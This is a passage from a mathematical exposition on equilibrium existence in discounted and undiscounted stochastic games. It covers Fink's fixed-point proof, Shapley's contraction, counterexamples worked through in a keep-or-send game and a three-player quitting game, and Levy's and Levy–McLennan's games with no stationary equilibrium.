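X is compact and convex. A stationary profile is a finite list of probabilities that are at least 0 and add up to 1 for each player in each state. These conditions define a closed and bounded set, and any weighted average of two such lists also satisfies them. In the keep-or-send game, X is the unit square of pairs (p, q), where p and q are the probabilities that players 1 and 2 send.

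Φ(x) is nonempty because each player i faces a finite Markov decision process when the others use x₋ᵢ, and every such process has a stationary strategy that is optimal from every state.

To see that Φ(x) is convex, let Uᵢ(s) be the most that player i can get from state s against x₋ᵢ. With r̄ᵢ and p̄ as before, the averages over the opponents' random choices, these values satisfy

Uᵢ(s) = max over aᵢ of [ r̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ) + γ Σₛ′ p̄(s′ | s, aᵢ) Uᵢ(s′) ].

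Call an action optimal in s if it attains this maximum. A stationary strategy is optimal from every state exactly when it uses only optimal actions:

- If it uses only optimal actions, the numbers Uᵢ(s) solve the strategy's own recursive equations. Those equations have only one solution, so the strategy earns Uᵢ(s) from every s.
- If it sometimes uses another action in some state s, the average of the square brackets there is below Uᵢ(s). The numbers Uᵢ then don't solve the strategy's recursive equations, so it earns less than Uᵢ from at least one state.

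A stationary reply by player i is therefore optimal exactly when, in each state, it uses only actions that are optimal in that state. Any average of two such replies also uses only optimal actions.

For the closed graph, recall that payoffs under a stationary profile are V = (I − γP)⁻¹r. The entries of P and r are sums of products of the players' probabilities, and the inverse always exists, so payoffs change continuously with the profile. Now suppose x⁽ᵏ⁾ approaches x and y⁽ᵏ⁾ approaches y, with y⁽ᵏ⁾ in Φ(x⁽ᵏ⁾). For every other stationary strategy zᵢ of player i,

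Vᵢ(s; yᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾, x₋ᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾) ≥ Vᵢ(s; zᵢ, x₋ᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾).

Both sides converge, so the inequality also holds for yᵢ and x₋ᵢ. Hence y belongs to Φ(x).

By Kakutani's theorem, some profile x belongs to Φ(x). Each player's strategy in x is optimal, from every state, among stationary replies to the others' strategies. Strategies with memory can't do better, so x is a stationary equilibrium.

In the keep-or-send game, player 1's best reply is to send for certain if q is below 5/12 and to keep for certain if q is above it. Player 2's best reply is to keep for certain if p is below 2/3 and to send for certain if p is above it. At the thresholds, the players are indifferent, so every probability is a best reply. In the square of pairs (p, q), these replies form line segments that fill the jumps in each player's graph, and the two graphs cross at (2/3, 5/12). If each player had to use probability 0 or 1 at its threshold,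 the graphs would have gaps there and would never meet.

### Why convexity doesn't need a concave payoff

Proofs that the best replies in a one-shot game form a convex set usually assume that each player's payoff is concave in its own strategy, meaning that a mixture of two strategies gives at least the corresponding average of their payoffs. In a stochastic game, a player's payoff can be far from concave in its own strategy.

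Suppose a single player starts in state 1, with discount factor γ = 3/4. Staying in state 1 yields 1 per stage. Moving to state 2 yields 0 at that stage, and the player then remains in state 2 forever, where working yields 4/3 per stage and idling yields 0. One strategy stays in state 1 and would idle in state 2 if it got there. Another strategy moves to state 2 and works. Both are worth 4 from state 1. If the player instead averages their action probabilities, moving with probability 1/2 at each stage in state 1 and working with probability 1/2 at each stage in state 2, then state 2 is worth only 8/3 and state 1 is worth 2.4.

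A player who tossed a coin once before play and then followed one of the two original strategies would still get 4. But averaging the two strategies' probabilities makes the player randomise again in every state, so the player may move to state 2 and then idle there.

Φ(x) is still convex because it contains only replies that are optimal from every state. The strategy that idles in state 2 isn't optimal from that state, so it isn't in Φ(x). If the definition required optimality only from state 1, Φ(x) would include both original strategies but not their average, and Kakutani's theorem wouldn't apply.

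The same point limits Fink's remark that the proof also works if the players' strategies must lie in a closed convex subset of X, and so covers games with constraints. The remark is true if the constraints apply to each player and each state separately. If they link different states, as when a player must use the same action probabilities in several of them, the player may have no strategy that is optimal from every state, and Φ(x) is then empty.

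The proof has several variants. Sorin applies Kakutani's theorem to replies in the one-stage games whose continuation values come from the current profile x. These replies form a convex set because a player's payoff in a one-stage game is linear in its own mixed action. A fixed point is an equilibrium by the one-shot deviation principle. Takahashi looks for a fixed point among pairs of values and strategies, using Ky Fan and Glicksberg's generalisation of Kakutani's theorem to infinite-dimensional spaces. The generalisation is needed because a mixed action over infinitely many actions isn't a finite list of probabilities.

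Sobel (1971), in *Noncooperative Stochastic Games*, uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which concerns continuous functions that assign one point to each point. One can build such a function by adapting a map that Nash used for one-shot games. In every state, increase the probability of each action in proportion to what player i would gain by using it once, then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1:

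xᵢ′(a | s) = [ xᵢ(a | s) + g(a) ] / [ 1 + Σ g(b) ], where g(a) = max(0, Qᵢ(s, a) − Vᵢ(s)).

This map is continuous, so it has a fixed point. If player i had a positive gain in state s at the fixed point, every action that player i uses in s would have a positive gain. But Vᵢ(s) is the average of Qᵢ(s, a) over those actions, so they can't all be better than average. So no gain is positive, and the fixed point is an equilibrium.

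### Shapley's contraction argument for zero-sum games

For two players with opposite interests, Shapley had a simpler argument that also gives a method of calculation. It starts with a guess v(s) of what player 1 will win from each state s onward. Using these guesses as continuation values gives a one-stage zero-sum game at each state, with payoffs r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a)v(s′) to player 1. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, this game has a value, written Tv(s), such that player 1 can guarantee winning at least Tv(s) and player 2 can guarantee losing no more than Tv(s).

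If two zero-sum games have the same actions and their payoffs never differ by more than d, their values differ by at most d, because a player who uses its optimal strategy from one game in the other loses at most d of its guarantee. Suppose two guesses v and w differ by at most D in every state. The payoffs of the one-stage games then differ by at most γD, and so

|Tv(s) − Tw(s)| ≤ γD in every state s.

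T is therefore a contraction, meaning that applying it to two guesses multiplies the distance between them by at most γ. T can't have two different fixed points, because the distance between them would have to be at most γ times itself. Starting from any guess, repeated applications of T converge to its only fixed point, which is the value of the stochastic game. The players' optimal strategies in the one-stage games at this fixed point form optimal stationary strategies for the whole game.

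Suppose player 1 in the keep-or-send game wants to maximise its payoff minus player 2's, and player 2 wants to minimise this difference. Then

Tv(1) = max( 1 + (3/4)v(1), −3 + (3/4)v(2) ) and Tv(2) = min( 2 + (3/4)v(2), (3/4)v(1) ).

Starting from zero, the guesses for state 1 are 1, 1.75, 2.3125 and so on, approaching the value 4. The distance from 4 shrinks by a quarter each time. The value in state 2 is 3.

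With general payoffs, this argument still works for one player at a time. If the opponents' stationary strategies are fixed, the player's own problem gives a contraction, which Fink uses to calculate the value of the best reply. But the argument fails when the players all choose at once, because the one-stage games can have several equilibria with different payoffs, so a guess at the values no longer determines the next one. Even with a rule for choosing among the equilibria, payoffs can jump as the guess changes.

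The keep-or-send game has such a jump at its equilibrium values. In state 1, player 1 is indifferent between keeping and sending, while player 2 gets 4 if player 1 keeps and 6 if player 1 sends. Player 1 prefers to send if its continuation value in state 2 rises by 0.001 and to keep if it falls by 0.001, so a tiny change in this value can change player 2's payoff by 2. This can't happen in a zero-sum turn-based game, because when one player is indifferent between two actions, so is the other.

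One can still update both players' values repeatedly, with each player choosing the better action given the current values. If all values start at zero, the players first choose (keep, keep), then (send, keep), (send, send) and (keep, send), and in the fifth round they return to (keep, keep). Their choices never settle, because if they did, the values would approach those of one deterministic profile, and in every deterministic profile of this game some player would strictly gain by switching.

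### When action sets or payoffs break the assumptions

The keep-or-send game also shows why players must be able to randomise. Without mixed actions, X would consist only of the four corners of the square, and no corner is an equilibrium.

Compactness matters because a player may have no best action without it, as when a lone player names a whole number k and receives 1 − 1/k. With two players, even an approximate equilibrium may not exist. Suppose each player names a whole number, and the player with the higher number wins 1 from the other. Against any mixed strategy, a player can name a number high enough to win with a probability of at least 99 per cent, which gives an expected payoff of at least 0.98. Since the payoffs sum to zero, at least one player gets zero or less and could gain at least 0.98 by switching to such a number. So even if only the first stage counts, no profile is an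 ε-equilibrium for any ε below 0.98.

Fink remarks that the same techniques yield "ε-effective" strategies when action sets are arbitrary. This is true only of one player's replies to fixed opponents. The whole-number game shows that it can't be true of ε-equilibria.

The whole-number game also relies on the usual definition of a mixed strategy, which requires the probabilities of 1, 2, 3 and so on to add up to 1. A player therefore can't choose evenly among all whole numbers. Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe (2026), in *All Games Have Equilibria*, argue that research on infinite games has become a patchwork of preconditions and counterexamples, and propose revising this definition. Their revision enlarges the set of strategies, so it doesn't contradict the counterexample for ordinary mixed strategies.

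Continuity is needed even when the action sets are compact. Suppose the players choose from all numbers between 0 and 1, inclusive, instead of whole numbers. This set is compact. The higher number again wins, except that 1 loses to every smaller number and ties with itself. Whatever strategy the opponent uses, a player can choose a number just below 1 that almost certainly wins, so there is still no approximate equilibrium.

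Transitions have to be continuous too. Suppose a lone player chooses a number a from 0 to 1 at every stage and receives a. If a is below 1, the game goes on as before, but choosing 1 moves it to a state where the payoff is always 0. With γ = 3/4, choosing the same a below 1 at every stage gives a total discounted payoff of 4a, while choosing 1 at the first stage gives 1. The player can get arbitrarily close to 4 but can't reach it, so no strategy is optimal and the game has no equilibrium.

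### Players who care about the long-run average

The remaining assumption is that γ is below 1. Completely patient players, who care only about long-run average payoffs, may have no stationary equilibrium even in a finite game. Flesch, Thuijsman and Vrieze (1997) proved this with a three-player game in *Cyclic Markov Equilibria in Stochastic Games*.

At every stage each player either continues or quits. While everyone continues, all receive 0. As soon as anyone quits, the game moves to a state where the players receive the same payoffs for ever. These depend on who quit:

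| Who quits | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Player 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Player 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Players 1 and 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Players 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Players 1 and 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The players sit in a circle. A player who quits alone gets 1, the next player gets 3 and the one after that gets 0, so each player would like the player before them to quit.

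Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the players' probabilities of quitting at each stage under a stationary profile. Rotating the players' numbers doesn't change the game, so each case below also covers its rotations.

- If nobody ever quits, everyone gets 0, and any player could get 1 by quitting.
- If player 1 quits for certain, player 2 prefers to continue. Player 3 then prefers to quit, which gives it 1 instead of 0. But then player 1 would rather continue and get 3.
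- If only player 1 ever quits, player 3 gets 0 and could get 1 by quitting.
- If only players 1 and 2 ever quit, neither of them for certain, player 2 gets at most 1 by quitting and 3 by waiting for player 1.

The only remaining possibility is that all three probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1, so every player must be indifferent. If player 1 quits, it gets 1 unless player 3 quits too, which is worth 1 − p₃ on average. If it waits until somebody else quits, it gets p₃(3 − 2p₂)/(p₂ + p₃ − p₂p₃). These are equal when

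p₂ = p₃(2 + p₃)/(1 + p₃²),

which is larger than p₃. Player 1's indifference therefore requires p₂ > p₃. By the same calculation, player 2's requires p₃ > p₁ and player 3's requires p₁ > p₂. All three can't be true, so the game has no stationary equilibrium. Flesch and colleagues prove that it doesn't even have stationary ε-equilibria when ε is small.

The players can instead take turns. Player 1 quits with probability 1/2 at the first stage, player 2 at the second and player 3 at the third, and then the cycle repeats until somebody quits. The others continue for certain when it isn't their turn. The expected payoffs g satisfy

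g = ½(1, 3, 0) + ¼(0, 1, 3) + ⅛(3, 0, 1) + ⅛g,

so g = (1, 2, 1). Solan, in *Uniform Equilibrium*, checks that nobody wants to deviate. If player 1 continues at the first stage, the expected payoffs from the second stage onward are (1, 1, 2).

| Player | Value of quitting at stage 1 | Value of continuing at stage 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Player 2 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Player 3 | 1 | 1 |

The other stages are the same with the players' roles rotated. Deviating forever doesn't help either, because the other two players keep taking their turns and one of them will eventually quit. This is a Markov equilibrium, since each strategy depends on the stage number as well as the state. According to Flesch and colleagues, every equilibrium of the game is cyclic. According to Solan, the equilibrium payoffs are the edges of the triangle with corners (1, 2, 1), (1, 1, 2) and (2, 1, 1).

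For any γ below 1, the same game does have a stationary equilibrium, by Fink's theorem. When γ = 0.99, for example, the players are in equilibrium if each quits with a probability of about 0.0096 at each stage. Waiting in the hope that the predecessor quits now brings a loss, which balances the possible gain. As the players become more patient and γ approaches 1, their probability of quitting falls toward zero. In the limit nobody ever quits, which isn't an equilibrium.

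With average payoffs, the proof fails at the closed-graph step because payoffs can jump. If every player quits with the same tiny positive probability, the game ends eventually and each player's expected average payoff is about 4/3. If the probability is exactly zero, each player gets 0.

In some games, average payoffs don't jump. Neyman cites Sobel's result that stationary equilibria exist for average payoffs in irreducible games, where play keeps returning to the same set of states whatever stationary strategies the players use. No decision in these games has permanent consequences like those of quitting.

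### Is there always an equilibrium for very patient players?

If players may use memory, nobody knows whether every finite stochastic game with three or more very patient players has an approximate equilibrium that doesn't depend on exactly how patient they are. Solan states the question in terms of a uniform equilibrium payoff, which is a payoff vector such that, for every ε > 0, some strategy profile is an ε-equilibrium with payoffs within ε of the vector in every sufficiently long finite-horizon game and in every discounted game with γ close enough to 1. Fink's theorem doesn't settle this, because it may give a different profile for every γ.

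Jean-François Mertens and Neyman proved in 1981 that the answer is yes for two-player zero-sum games, and Nicolas Vieille proved it for all finite two-player games in 2000. For three players, Solan showed in *Three-Player Absorbing Games* (1999) that absorbing games have an undiscounted equilibrium payoff. In an absorbing game, play can leave only one of the states, as in the quitting game above. Neyman's 2026 paper lists the general question for three or more players as open.

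Cycles like the one in the quitting game don't always exist with four players. Solan also describes a four-player game for which a common way of constructing equilibria fails. In that construction, players stay close to one stationary profile, occasionally try other actions with small probability, and punish anyone whose behaviour fails a statistical test. The game could still have an equilibrium in some other kind of strategy.

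Solan and Vieille (2025), in *Undiscounted Equilibrium in Positive Recursive Absorbing Games with Non-Rectangular Absorption Structure*, study another class of games with any number of players, in which everyone receives 0 until play ends and a positive payoff afterwards. They group the action profiles that certainly keep the game going by linking any two that differ in only one player's action. They call a group rectangular if it consists of every combination of some set of actions for each player, and prove that an equilibrium payoff exists if no group is rectangular.

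For example, suppose each of two players has a safe and a risky action, and the game can end only if both choose the risky one. The other three profiles form a single group, which isn't rectangular because it lacks the combination of the two risky actions. In a rectangular group, if either of two players can switch actions alone without ending the game, both can also switch together without ending it. The only group in the quitting game is the single profile in which everyone continues. This group is rectangular, so the new theorem doesn't cover that game.

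Simon, Solan and Tomkowicz (2026), in *Multiplayer Stopping Games with a Conditionally Atomless Filtration*, study games in which the payoffs for stopping may change randomly over time. They prove that every such game with three players has an ε-equilibrium for every ε > 0, provided that expected payoffs are finite. Part of the proof uses a periodic construction like that of Flesch and colleagues. For more than three players, they assume that the players keep receiving enough new random information to use it as a public lottery. They don't know whether an equilibrium always exists without this assumption.

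Existence is easier to prove when an outside device helps the players coordinate. Solan and Vieille proved in 2002 that every finite stochastic game has a uniform correlated equilibrium payoff. In such an equilibrium, the device sends each player private recommendations during play, and no player gains much by ignoring them. The device doesn't need to observe what the players do.

### Countably many states

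A discounted game can also have infinitely many states that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, such as the number of customers in a queue or a fish stock measured in whole tonnes, with no upper limit on either. Federgruen (1978), in *On N-person stochastic games by denumerable state space*, proved that equilibria exist whenever 0 ≤ γ < 1 and the players' action sets are compact. Fink had already remarked that the 1964 proof extends to countably many states if stage payoffs are bounded.

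Sorin sketches a proof for games with finite action sets and bounded payoffs, approximating the infinite game by finite ones. The nth finite game keeps the first n states and replaces all the others with a single absorbing state with payoff 0. Each finite game has a stationary equilibrium x⁽ⁿ⁾. The players' equilibrium action probabilities in state 1 converge along some subsequence of these games, those in state 2 also converge along a further subsequence of that one, and so on. Along the diagonal sequence, which takes its kth game from the kth subsequence, the equilibria converge in every state to a stationary profile x.

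To show that x is an equilibrium, we compare its payoffs with those from x⁽ⁿ⁾. For any starting state and any T, play under x stays within some finite set of states for the first T stages with probability as close to 1 as we like. For large n, the finite game contains all these states, and x⁽ⁿ⁾ is almost the same as x in each of them. Because of discounting, payoffs after stage T matter little when T is large. The payoffs from x⁽ⁿ⁾ therefore converge to those from x, and the same argument applies when one player deviates to any fixed stationary strategy. No such deviation is profitable in the finite games, so none is profitable in the limit.

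Payoffs must not grow too fast from state to state. Suppose a lone player, starting in state 1, moves from state n to state n + 1 at each stage until it decides to stop, and stopping in state n gives a one-time payoff of (4/3)ⁿ⁻¹ × n/(n + 1). With γ = 3/4, the discounted value of stopping in state n is n/(n + 1). Stopping one stage later is always better, but never stopping gives a payoff of zero, so no strategy is optimal.

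The extension to countably many states also covers games whose payoffs and transition probabilities change from stage to stage. As Neyman notes, including the stage number in the state turns such a game into one with fixed rules and countably many states. A stationary equilibrium of the enlarged game is a Markov equilibrium of the original.

Federgruen also obtained equilibria for long-run average payoffs as limits of discounted equilibria as γ approaches 1. This requires extra conditions on how play returns to states under stationary strategies. Even with discounting, some games with a continuum of states have no stationary equilibrium, because choosing convergent strategies one state at a time no longer works.

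### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem guarantees at least one stationary equilibrium, but there may be many. Suppose that in each of ten states, two players get 1 each if they choose the same side and 0 otherwise, and that their choices don't affect the next state. In each state, it is an equilibrium for both to choose left, both to choose right or both to toss a fair coin. Any combination of these across the ten states is a stationary equilibrium, so the game has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 of them. With γ = 3/4, each player's expected discounted payoff is 4 if they always choose the same side and 2 if they always toss coins.

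Nor does an equilibrium have to be efficient: the only stationary one in the keep-or-send game isn't.

Kakutani's theorem shows that a fixed point exists but doesn't provide a way to find it. In zero-sum games, repeatedly applying Shapley's contraction converges to the value, and one can calculate in advance how many rounds a given accuracy requires. At γ = 3/4, 17 rounds reduce the initial error by more than 99 per cent. With general payoffs, the corresponding procedure can cycle for ever, as in the keep-or-send game, and an exact equilibrium may require irrational probabilities even when every number defining the game is rational.

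## Continuous state spaces where no stationary equilibrium exists

The proof for countable games chooses convergent strategies one state at a time. This method fails when the state can be any number in an interval, such as an exactly measured fish stock. A stationary strategy in such a game must also be measurable, a weak regularity condition that keeps expected payoffs well defined. Some of these games have no stationary equilibrium, but this was not known until 2013.

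### Where the finite proof breaks

Suppose chance draws a new state from the interval 0 to 1 at every stage, whatever the players do. In every state, two players get 1 each if both choose left, 2 each if both choose right, and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that the interval is divided into equal strips, numbering 2, 4, 8 or any higher power of 2, and that both players choose left in the first strip, right in the second, and continue alternating. Each of these striped profiles is a stationary equilibrium. With γ = 3/4, it gives each player 1.5 × 4 = 6 on average over the starting states.

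As the strips get narrower, each player chooses left in about half of any given interval, so the natural limit is a profile in which both toss a fair coin in every state. That profile gives each player only 3, and it isn't an equilibrium, because right earns 1 and left earns 1/2 against an opponent who tosses a fair coin. Best replies therefore no longer have a closed graph. Requiring convergence in each state doesn't help, because in almost every state the players keep switching between left and right as the strips narrow, along any subsequence. Saldi, Arslan and Yüksel (2024), in *General-Sum Markov Games with Borel Spaces*, say the main difficulty is that no suitable notion of convergence for strategies makes the fixed-point theorem apply.

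The standard alternative, which He and Sun also use, is to look for a fixed point among values instead of strategies. Given a function v that specifies every player's continuation value in every state, each state has a one-stage game with a set of equilibrium payoffs. A selection is a function that picks one of these equilibrium payoffs in each state. If v is itself one of these selections, the corresponding actions form a stationary equilibrium by the one-shot deviation principle.

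The fixed-point theorem guarantees such a v only if the set of selections is closed and convex, and in general it is neither. In the example, the one-stage game has three equilibria, worth 2/3, 1 and 2 to each player, plus a discounted continuation value that is the same in all three. The average of 1 and 2 is not one of these values, so the set is not convex. Continuation values affect today's game only through their average over the possible next states, so the set would have to be closed under convergence of averages, and it is not. Selections that alternate between 1 and 2 on ever narrower intervals of equal length average about 1.5 over any fixed interval, so they converge to the function that equals 1.5 everywhere, which is not a selection.

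The set of equilibrium payoffs can also be non-convex in finite games, but Fink avoids this problem by working with strategies, which is possible because payoffs depend continuously on strategies when there are finitely many states. The problem doesn't arise in zero-sum games, because each one-stage game has a single value.

A failed proof doesn't show that an equilibrium is missing. The game above has an obvious one, in which both players always choose right.

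### A game without even approximate stationary equilibria

Levy (2013), in *Discounted Stochastic Games with No Stationary Nash Equilibrium*, presents two counterexamples. The first has finitely many players with two actions each. Only one player makes a decision in each state, and transitions are deterministic.

A state specifies the active player and an infinite sequence of +1s and −1s. The active player sees the whole sequence and chooses left or right. The choice affects that player's payoff, the payoff of the previous player in a fixed rotation, and whether the game continues.

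| First entry | Action | Active player gets | Previous player gets | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | left | 0 | 1/γ | the game continues |
| +1 | right | 0.3 | 0 | the game ends |
| −1 | left | 0.7 | 1/γ | the game ends |
| −1 | right | 0 | 0 | the game continues |

If the game continues, the next player in the rotation becomes active and the sequence loses its first entry. The rotation is long enough that players can almost ignore their own next turn. With γ = 3/4 and 25 players, all payoffs from that turn onward are worth at most about 0.004 to the active player.

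The payoff of 1/γ arrives one stage later, so its discounted value is exactly 1. Let ℓ be the probability that the next player would choose left. The active player expects ℓ from left and 0.3 from right if the first entry is +1, and 0.7 from left and ℓ from right if it is −1. If the next player's choice is certain, the active player therefore does best to match it when the entry is +1 and to choose the opposite action when it is −1.

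Now suppose there is a stationary equilibrium. If the next player doesn't randomise, the active player doesn't either, because ℓ is then 0 or 1 and one action is clearly better. Exactly two states can lead to any given state, one whose sequence begins with +1 and one whose sequence begins with −1. The active player can be indifferent in at most one of them, since ℓ can't be close to both 0.3 and 0.7.

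Suppose we draw the active player at random and toss a fair coin for each entry of the sequence. Let u be the probability that the active player randomises in the resulting state. The next state has the same distribution, so the next player also randomises with probability u. The active player can randomise only if the next player does, and then only in one of the two states that lead to that next state. Hence u ≤ u/2, so u = 0.

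In almost every state, therefore, the active player chooses one action with certainty. This action matches the next player's if the first entry is +1 and is the opposite if it is −1. Applying this rule repeatedly shows that reversing any single entry, however far along the sequence, reverses the active player's choice.

No measurable strategy can do this. For any measurable strategy, some finite number of entries, say the first thousand, is enough to predict the choice correctly in 99 per cent of states. But reversing the next entry after those reverses the choice and leaves the prediction as it was, so the prediction can be right in only half of the states. (For this step, Levy uses the Hewitt–Savage zero–one law.)

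With γ = 3/4 and 25 players, the argument also rules out stationary ε-equilibria for every ε below 0.02. Levy shows that the result still holds after small changes to the payoffs, the transition probabilities and the discount factor.

This is consistent with Federgruen's theorem on countable state spaces. The states reachable from a given state by moving forwards and backwards through the game form a countable family, and each family has a stationary equilibrium. But there are uncountably many families, and no measurable strategy profile is an equilibrium on all of them. Levy notes that one could drop measurability in games like this, but the resulting strategies could not be constructed explicitly.

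An equilibrium is easy to describe when players have memory. The player who starts the game plans to choose left. Every later player adopts the previous player's plan if the previous entry was +1 and the opposite plan if it was −1. If the sequence starts +1, −1, −1, for example, the first four plans are left, left, right and left. Nobody gains by departing from their plan. In this example, the second player ends the game by choosing left and gets 0.7, but would get nothing by choosing right, because the third player plans to choose right. (The paper has each player respond to the previous player's actual choice, but then the second player would do better to choose right.) A stationary strategy can't follow such plans, because they depend on entries that have dropped out of the sequence. Knowing the stage number isn't enough either, since Levy proves that the game has no subgame-perfect equilibrium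 in Markov strategies.

### The second example and its correction

Many economic models include a random shock that spreads the next state over a range of values. To express this, they often assume absolutely continuous transitions. This means that there is one fixed probability distribution over states such that any set with probability zero under it also has probability zero of containing the next state, whatever the current state and actions. The game above violates this condition because each of its uncountably many states leads to one particular state for certain.

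Levy reports that games with absolutely continuous transitions were already known to have a stationary ε-equilibrium for every ε > 0. The second example was supposed to show that they can still lack an exact stationary equilibrium. It used a two-player game, due to Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens, whose equilibria form a circle. For each equilibrium on the circle, the construction needed a slightly altered game with no equilibrium near that one.

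Andrew McLennan found that the proof had overlooked some equilibria of the altered games. He also proved a topological theorem which implies that no other game could replace the one by Kohlberg and Mertens. The mistake also affected a continuous-time example by Levy, discussed in Levy (2021), that relied on the same construction. The original conclusion was still right. Levy and McLennan (2015), in *Corrigendum to "Discounted Stochastic Games with No Stationary Nash Equilibrium"*, describe the error and give a new game, found by Levy, that has no stationary equilibrium.

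### The eight-player game

The state t is a number from 0 to 1, and the players are A, B, C, C′, D, D′, E and F. From state t, play continues with probability (1 − t)h/64, where h is the number of players among C, C′, D and D′ who choose 1 rather than 0. If play continues, the next state is drawn uniformly from between t and 1. Otherwise the game moves to state 1, where all payoffs are zero forever.

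All stage payoffs in state t contain the factor 1 − t, and the chance of continuing is at most 1/16. Most of a player's payoff from state t onward therefore comes from the current stage.

A and B play a small base game, which also produces a score for C and a score for D.

| A | B | Payoffs to A and B | Scores of C and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| up | left | 1, 1 | −1, 1 |
| up | middle | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
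| up | right | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| down | left | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| down | middle | 1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| down | right | 1, 1 | −1, −1 |

The base game has four equilibria without randomisation: up-left, up-middle, down-middle and down-right. Mixtures of two neighbours in this order are equilibria too, so the equilibria form a chain of three segments. Along the chain, the pair of scores moves from (−1, 1) to (1, 1), then to (1, −1) and (−1, −1). It traces three sides of a square centred on (0, 0), and at least one of the two scores is always 1 or −1. (Levy and McLennan's 2014 draft still used the game by Kohlberg and Mertens, with its full circle of equilibria. The final version shows that the circle isn't needed.)

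A tiny change in A's and B's payoffs can leave any one of the four corners as the only equilibrium. E and F each choose −1 or 1, and depending on these choices, A and B play one of four slightly altered versions of the base game.

C's stage payoff is 1 − t times the quantity minus C's score plus or minus 1/16. The 1/16 comes from a game of matching pennies between C and C′, and the payoff of C′ is always the negative of C's. The payoffs of D and D′ have the same form, with D's score in place of C's.

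### How future payoffs steer current ones

Call the discounted value that C expects if play continues C's prospects. They affect current play through a chain of reactions:

1. If C's prospects are good, C would like the game to continue and C′ would like it to stop. This tilts their game of matching pennies. In equilibrium, C chooses 1 with probability 1/2 + c/16, where c stands for C's prospects. If c = 0.4, for example, the probability is 0.525. D behaves in the same way.
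2. E's and F's payoffs depend on these small departures from one half. Roughly speaking, E does best by choosing the sign of C's prospects, and F by choosing the sign of D's.
3. Those two signs select the version of the base game whose only equilibrium gives C and D scores with the same signs.
4. Since stage payoffs are minus the scores, C gets about −1 now, times 1 − t, if C's prospects are good, and about +1 if they are bad. The same goes for D.

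A player with good prospects is thus paid badly now, and the reverse. To see why this is impossible in the long run, let V_C(t) and V_D(t) be C's and D's values in state t, and let W_C(t) and W_D(t) be the integrals of these values from t to 1. C's prospects in state t are γW_C(t)/(1 − t), so they have the same sign as W_C(t). Now consider

J(t) = ½ W_C(t)² + ½ W_D(t)².

At t = 1 there are no states left to integrate over, so J(1) = 0. But as t increases, the values at t drop out of the integrals. Because these values have the opposite sign to the integrals, removing them moves the integrals further from zero. In symbols,

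J′(t) = −W_C(t)V_C(t) − W_D(t)V_D(t) > 0.

J can't be negative at t = 0, so it can't keep rising and still be zero at t = 1. This contradiction rules out a stationary equilibrium.

### Why the game needs an erratic function

The steering could fail in states where C's and D's prospects are both zero, so the argument has to show that such states have total length zero. These prospects are integrals of C's and D's values. If both integrals were zero on a set of states of positive length, both values would be zero almost everywhere in that set. This is impossible because no equilibrium of the base game or its altered versions brings both values close to zero.

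The steering could also fail where E or F is indifferent and randomises. If F did exactly what step 2 suggests, the game would have a stationary equilibrium. In it, D's prospects are always zero and C's are always negative. F is indifferent and can randomise so that B chooses middle while A mixes between up and down with about equal probability. The scores are then about 1 and 0, so C gets about −1 at every stage. C has bad prospects and bad current payoffs at the same time, and the integral W_C can return to zero as t approaches 1.

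To prevent this, Levy and McLennan add a term that depends on the state to each player's comparison. Let ρ be a function with values between −1/2 and 1/2. E's choice now depends on the sign of W_C(t) + ρ(t)W_D(t), and F's on the sign of W_D(t) − ρ(t)W_C(t). One of them can be indifferent only if ρ(t) equals W_D(t)/W_C(t) or −W_C(t)/W_D(t). W_C and W_D are integrals of bounded functions, so they have derivatives at almost every t, and so do their ratios wherever the denominator isn't zero.

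The function ρ must be so erratic that it agrees with any function of this kind only on a set of length zero. A function with no derivative anywhere could still agree with a smooth one on a set that has positive length but contains no interval, so Levy and McLennan need a stronger condition. The path of a Brownian motion, the continuous-time version of a random walk, is continuous and satisfies this condition with probability one.

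The tilt can give the smaller of the two prospects the wrong sign, but only if it is less than half the size of the larger one. When this happens and C's prospects are the larger, C's term adds at least (13/16)(1 − t)|W_C| to J′ and D's term subtracts less than (19/32)(1 − t)|W_C|, so J still rises.

The example depends on the same lack of convexity that breaks the fixed-point proof. The scores that A and B can produce in equilibrium surround (0, 0) without including it. A single decision-maker couldn't replace A and B, because one person's optimal mixed choices form a convex set, and so do the resulting scores. The example also needs two scores. If slightly altered games could push a single score to 1 or to −1, other games in between would have an equilibrium with score 0, whereas a pair of scores can move around (0, 0) without passing through it.

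### What the example rules out

The eight-player game has finitely many actions, a compact state space and, if ρ is continuous, continuous payoffs. Its transitions are absolutely continuous and norm-continuous, meaning that a small change in t changes the probabilities of all sets of next states by a uniformly small amount. The same game has no stationary equilibrium for any discount factor γ strictly between 0 and 1, whereas Levy's first game has to be rebuilt for each γ.

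These assumptions are therefore not enough for a general existence theorem. To prove existence, one must restrict the game further, for example in how the next state depends on the current one, let the players observe a public lottery, or use a weaker solution concept than exact stationary equilibrium. The eight-player game, for instance, has stationary ε-equilibria for every ε > 0 because its transitions are absolutely continuous.

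### Equilibria that use the past

Both counterexamples have equilibria if players may remember what happened. This follows from a theorem of Mertens and Parthasarathy, in *Equilibria for Discounted Stochastic Games*, which guarantees a subgame-perfect equilibrium under the following assumptions:

- In every state, each player's set of actions is compact.
- Stage payoffs are continuous in the actions.
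- The distribution of the next state is norm-continuous in the actions.

Payoffs and transitions need only be measurable in the state, so they can be discontinuous in it. All three assumptions hold automatically when there are finitely many actions.

The third assumption is restrictive when there are infinitely many actions. In the fish war, the uncaught fish determine the next stock exactly. Two catches that differ by a gram therefore lead to different stocks, and the two distributions of the next state are as far apart as distributions can be. A normally distributed disturbance, for instance, would remove the problem. Mertens and Parthasarathy add that economic models usually include some randomness of this sort.

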